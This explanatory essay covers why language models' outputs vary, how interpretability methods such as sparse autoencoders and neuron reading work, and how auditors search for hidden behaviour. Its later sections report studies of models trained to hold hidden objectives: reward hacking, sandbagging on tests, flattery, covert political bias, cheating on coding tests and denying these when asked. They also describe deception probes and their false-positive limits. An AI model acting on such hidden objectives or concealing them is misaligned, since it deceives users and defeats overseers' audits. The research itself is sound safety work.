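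### Different answers to the same prompt

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Much of this variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the program draws tokens at random. An operator who wants to repeat an answer can reuse the same random numbers or set the temperature to zero, but in practice commercial services often return different texts even at temperature zero.

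The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A forward pass includes an enormous number of such sums. The differences are normally tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts may then diverge further.

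According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same results. Models run on graphics processors, which split a sum among many units working in parallel. Many engineers blamed unrepeatable outputs on these units finishing in an unpredictable order, but the company showed that this was largely mistaken. The paper reports that the operations in a typical forward pass don't depend on which unit finishes first.

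To save time, a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with demand. The server's software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Someone who knew the size of every batch could predict the effect exactly, but to the user it looks like chance.

The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size,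 all 1,000 texts were identical.

Repeatable outputs take longer to produce. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement, though Thinking Machines had not yet put much effort into making it faster. A different processor or software version may still change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can alter answers at temperature zero, especially for models that write out long reasoning, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion.

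A copy that predicts a model's output exactly therefore needs the same weights, hardware and software, and either the same batches or operations whose results don't depend on the batches. Often an exact match is unnecessary. Both versions of the sentence about Feynman were true, because he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. A forecast that the model would correctly state his birthplace would have been right all 1,000 times.

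### Small changes in wording

Rewriting a server's software does not make a model less sensitive to wording. A model can consistently give one answer to one phrasing of a question and a different answer to another phrasing. Nguyen notes that simple reversals of word order easily confuse models that handle hundreds of languages. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, rewording one request made an extremely rare harmful reply common.

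This sensitivity matters to a developer before release, because they know only roughly what people will ask. Someone who has the exact prompt and can run the model on it avoids the problem. Testing many phrasings, as Angell and colleagues did, gives a probability for a typical phrasing but no guarantee about the worst one.

Language models' sensitivity to small changes in wording is a shortfall of present methods, and nobody has proved that a capable model must be this sensitive. Users want some sensitivity, because adding the word "not" to a question should change the answer. The problem is that the reply can also change when the meaning of the question hasn't. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee against such changes for images, but there is no agreed measure of how far apart two sentences are in meaning, which a similar guarantee for text would need.

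Current methods also caused the variation in answers at temperature zero, and engineers can now remove it if they accept slower service. Operators choose to use random sampling and can turn it off at any time.

Unexpected abilities have the same status as sensitivity to wording. If training is computationally irreducible, nobody can work out a network's final weights much faster than by training it. But forecasters usually want a single number, such as a test score. Hinted forecasts have predicted such a score using models that each used a thousandth of the computation. No theorem shows whether this will work for other skills.

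## Reading the inside of a network with current methods

A developer who holds a model's weights can also try to predict its behaviour by working out what its parts do. They can record the activity of every neuron on any prompt, then switch some neurons off and run the prompt again. But the parts have no labels, so the developer can see that a certain weight is 0.0137 without knowing what it is for. Programmers have a similar problem with a compiled program whose source code they don't have, because it contains every instruction but lacks the names and comments that would explain them.

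Interpretability research tries to supply these labels. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its interpretability team's website, calls it surprising that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. This is practical opacity, a difficulty that comes from present tools and effort. Theorems show that a complete explanation may have to be long, that the smallest circuit can be hard to find, and that several circuits may fit one behaviour. But none implies that people can't understand the networks they actually train, so this difficulty may shrink as methods improve, and part of it apparently did in 2026.

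### More concepts than neurons

Early studies found many neurons that seemed to respond to several concepts, which makes it hard to label neurons one at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The most famous, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Instead of giving each concept its own neuron, the network gives it a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. Anthropic researchers studied this in very small networks in 2022. Three concepts, for example, can share two neurons:

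$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals for A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct result. If A and B are both present, the network stores their sum and the results are ½, ½ and 0, so each concept appears at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel and all three results are 0.

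Superposition therefore works well only when few of the concepts occur together, as is usually the case in text. It also works better in larger networks. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by only about 1/64, compared with ½ here, so the space has room for far more than 4,096 concepts.

This arithmetic shows that a network could store concepts this way, but not that training makes it do so. If trained networks do, a single neuron's activity mixes many unrelated concepts, and studying neurons one at a time will reveal little about the network.

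### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. It turns the model's activity $x$ at some layer into a much longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vf + c$$

Training chooses the weights $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small:

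$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of $f$ a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything.

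By 2025, several measurements had dampened the enthusiasm. One problem is that an autoencoder leaves out some of the activity it is meant to rebuild. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when the activity at one layer is replaced with an autoencoder's version, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI reported about a tenth for GPT-4 in the same year. Tracing a whole circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may increase the damage.

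The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, the overlap should have been much greater. Common quality scores don't reveal this kind of problem. An autoencoder can even score well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

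Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the model's activity, fitted to labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training, while classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse on those. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving autoencoder research lower priority. The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for, while a probe can only find something that people already have examples of.

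Related tools have produced some convincing explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features for Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

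### The case that neurons were readable all along

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They could trace circuits through the neurons without training a second network.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The audits left 2% to 4% unexplained.

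A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. In models such as Qwen and Llama, a neuron computes

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the model's current activity for a token and $g$ and $u$ are fixed lists of weights. SiLU is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor works like a gate. The second can be positive or negative, which lets the neuron respond strongly in either direction. Cammarata counts the two directions separately, because they may have different jobs.

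Cammarata's most direct evidence against superposition comes from image classifiers. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata trained a version with standard design improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, whereas a large one had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts to share, the smallest versions should instead have had the strangest mixtures.

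He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the things it detects were unrelated.

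*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Silencing the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activity on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered much more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

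In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires. Previous studies had mostly examined what makes it fire. After computing its activity $a$, a neuron adds $a \cdot w$ to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Because $w$ is a fixed list of numbers, the neuron always changes the stream along the same line, and only the strength and sign of the change vary.

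One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, because the answers are John the Ripper and John the apostle. An automatic description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

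Researchers switched off neurons in a model to see how it recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The model's knowledge is therefore spread across many neurons, but people can still interpret it.

### How far the barrier moved

The figure of 90% depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other sea voyages and steam engines. Someone could count this as one job, two or several. If only strong activity counts, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He asks readers to treat any such score as a rough guide.

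In 2023, by contrast, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure. That study and the one reporting 90% used different models and standards. Better tools, models that are easier to interpret and a more lenient definition of "one job" may all have contributed to the gap, but nobody has separated their effects.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. The response reports tests of 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models in the four ordinary families needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

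This limits what people can do with readable neurons, though it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. Reading the 286,000 labels for a single token at ten seconds each would take a person 33 days without a break. Software agents could read them faster, but someone would still have to turn the labels into an account of what the model is doing.

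The result about unrelated concepts has a different weakness, which is that Shone and Dunlap relied on the J-lens to find out what a neuron contributes. This method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), translates internal activity into the words it makes the model ready to produce. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that the J-lens is noisy and that some of the words it gives are spurious, and they have built a better version. The J-lens might also miss a contribution that doesn't correspond to any word.

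Even if superposition is rare in neurons, it may be common elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. She doesn't expect it in the neurons too, partly because concepts packed together everywhere would interfere with one another too much.

These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but not to return to the old view. For several years, many researchers believed that they had to untangle a network before they could study it. They now seem to have been mistaken about the evidence, at least for many neurons in the models studied so far. No theorem had ever supported their belief.

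### Predicting new inputs

A plausible label for part of a network is of little use unless it helps predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to find the label. If a researcher looks at 50 passages and writes "fires on legal language", that label only summarises those passages until someone tests it on others.

Tigges and colleagues ran tests of this kind on individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than a similar passage. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real.

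But an explanation that predicts what a neuron does may not predict what the model does. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The post also lists inputs on which the methods might fail, such as gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Goodfire's tests don't establish whether readable neurons would pass the post's test.

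Simple probes have passed a test close to this for one kind of behaviour, deception. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, fitted linear probes to the activity of Llama-3.3-70B on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty. They then tried the probes in quite different situations, such as one where the model concealed insider trading. A probe set to flag 1% of ordinary replies by mistake caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

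That is impressive for a method that only adds up weighted numbers, but it may not be enough for routine monitoring. Suppose 100 of a million replies are deceptive, or one in 10,000. The probe would catch between 95 and 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one in 100 flagged replies would be deceptive. Apollo's researchers considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

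Readable neurons do not yet beat trained probes and classifiers at tasks such as detecting harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing neurons this way has the advantage of requiring no labelled examples.

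### Audits for planted behaviours

An auditing game is a more demanding test. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group has to discover what it is. As with a real model, the auditors don't know what they are looking for, but the first group knows the answer and can score them.

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since a 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

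In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to it when asked. For half of the models, this training also penalised admissions directly, which made them harder to audit.

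The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It tried each model 16 times with each tool. Some of the overall success rates were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
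| Many replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes | no | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write a wide range of inputs, and none of them needed the weights. White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had milder extra training, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

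White-box access alone can't make an auditing agent worse, because the agent could have ignored the tool and just chatted with the model. The drop in performance must come from how it used the tool's output. For instance, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

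Tools that read a model's internals did help in some cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. In one version, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Two of the tools that need no access to internals succeeded in 15 attempts each.

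These results come from a fairly small model using current tools, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same access. The planted behaviours may also be a poor substitute for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, which may make that behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. The neuron methods may also benefit from this. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training, but their method compares each model with the version from before that training. If a fault arose during a model's original training, no earlier version without the fault is available for comparison.

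### Three views of what interpretability can achieve

The best-known case for optimism is *The urgency of interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that progress on features and circuits had made something like an "MRI for AI" achievable, but that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to understand them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* attributes to him an estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, and contrasts this with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027.

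Amodei bases his forecast on a track record and uses an analogy to illustrate the goal. The neuron findings of 2026 partly support the forecast, since they suggest that neurons are easier to read than he could have known. They give less support to the claim that the work will be finished in time. A hospital scanner is useful because doctors have learned from many patients which patterns go with which diseases. Interpretability researchers have few confirmed cases of dangerous hidden objectives to learn from, and researchers planted most of those.

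Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a human mind, and that people don't usually understand such systems by tracing every small part. Meteorologists, for example, study fronts and pressure rather than individual molecules. They also argue that years of work on sparse autoencoders and earlier methods have brought little practical benefit, and recommend studying larger patterns of activity across a network.

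Hendrycks and Hiscott's case combines an analogy with a track record, and the analogy is the weaker part. Researchers can measure every neuron in a network and rerun it with one neuron removed, which nobody can do with the molecules in a storm. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath draw a more hopeful comparison with biology, because complex mechanisms emerge there, as in AI models, without anyone programming them. Biologists have explained a great deal. The track record was a better argument in early 2025 than it is now, although the success of simple probes supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for studying larger patterns. Theorems about the length of complete explanations support their case only against people who want to explain everything.

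Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither looking inside models nor testing their behaviour will give very reliable protection against a deceptive system. One of his reasons is that current methods always leave part of a network unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. His conclusion is a judgement based on experience, including his team's disappointing results with autoencoders, and no theorem rules out a more reliable method.

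Of the three views, Nanda's fits the auditing results best, but the value of another layer depends on whether it catches what the others miss. If behavioural tests miss 40% of hidden objectives, internal tests miss 50%, and their failures are independent, using both would miss only 20%. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that independence can't be taken for granted. *AuditBench* also gives some reason for caution, because one of its hidden behaviours, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, was rarely revealed by chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent usually discovered it only with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.
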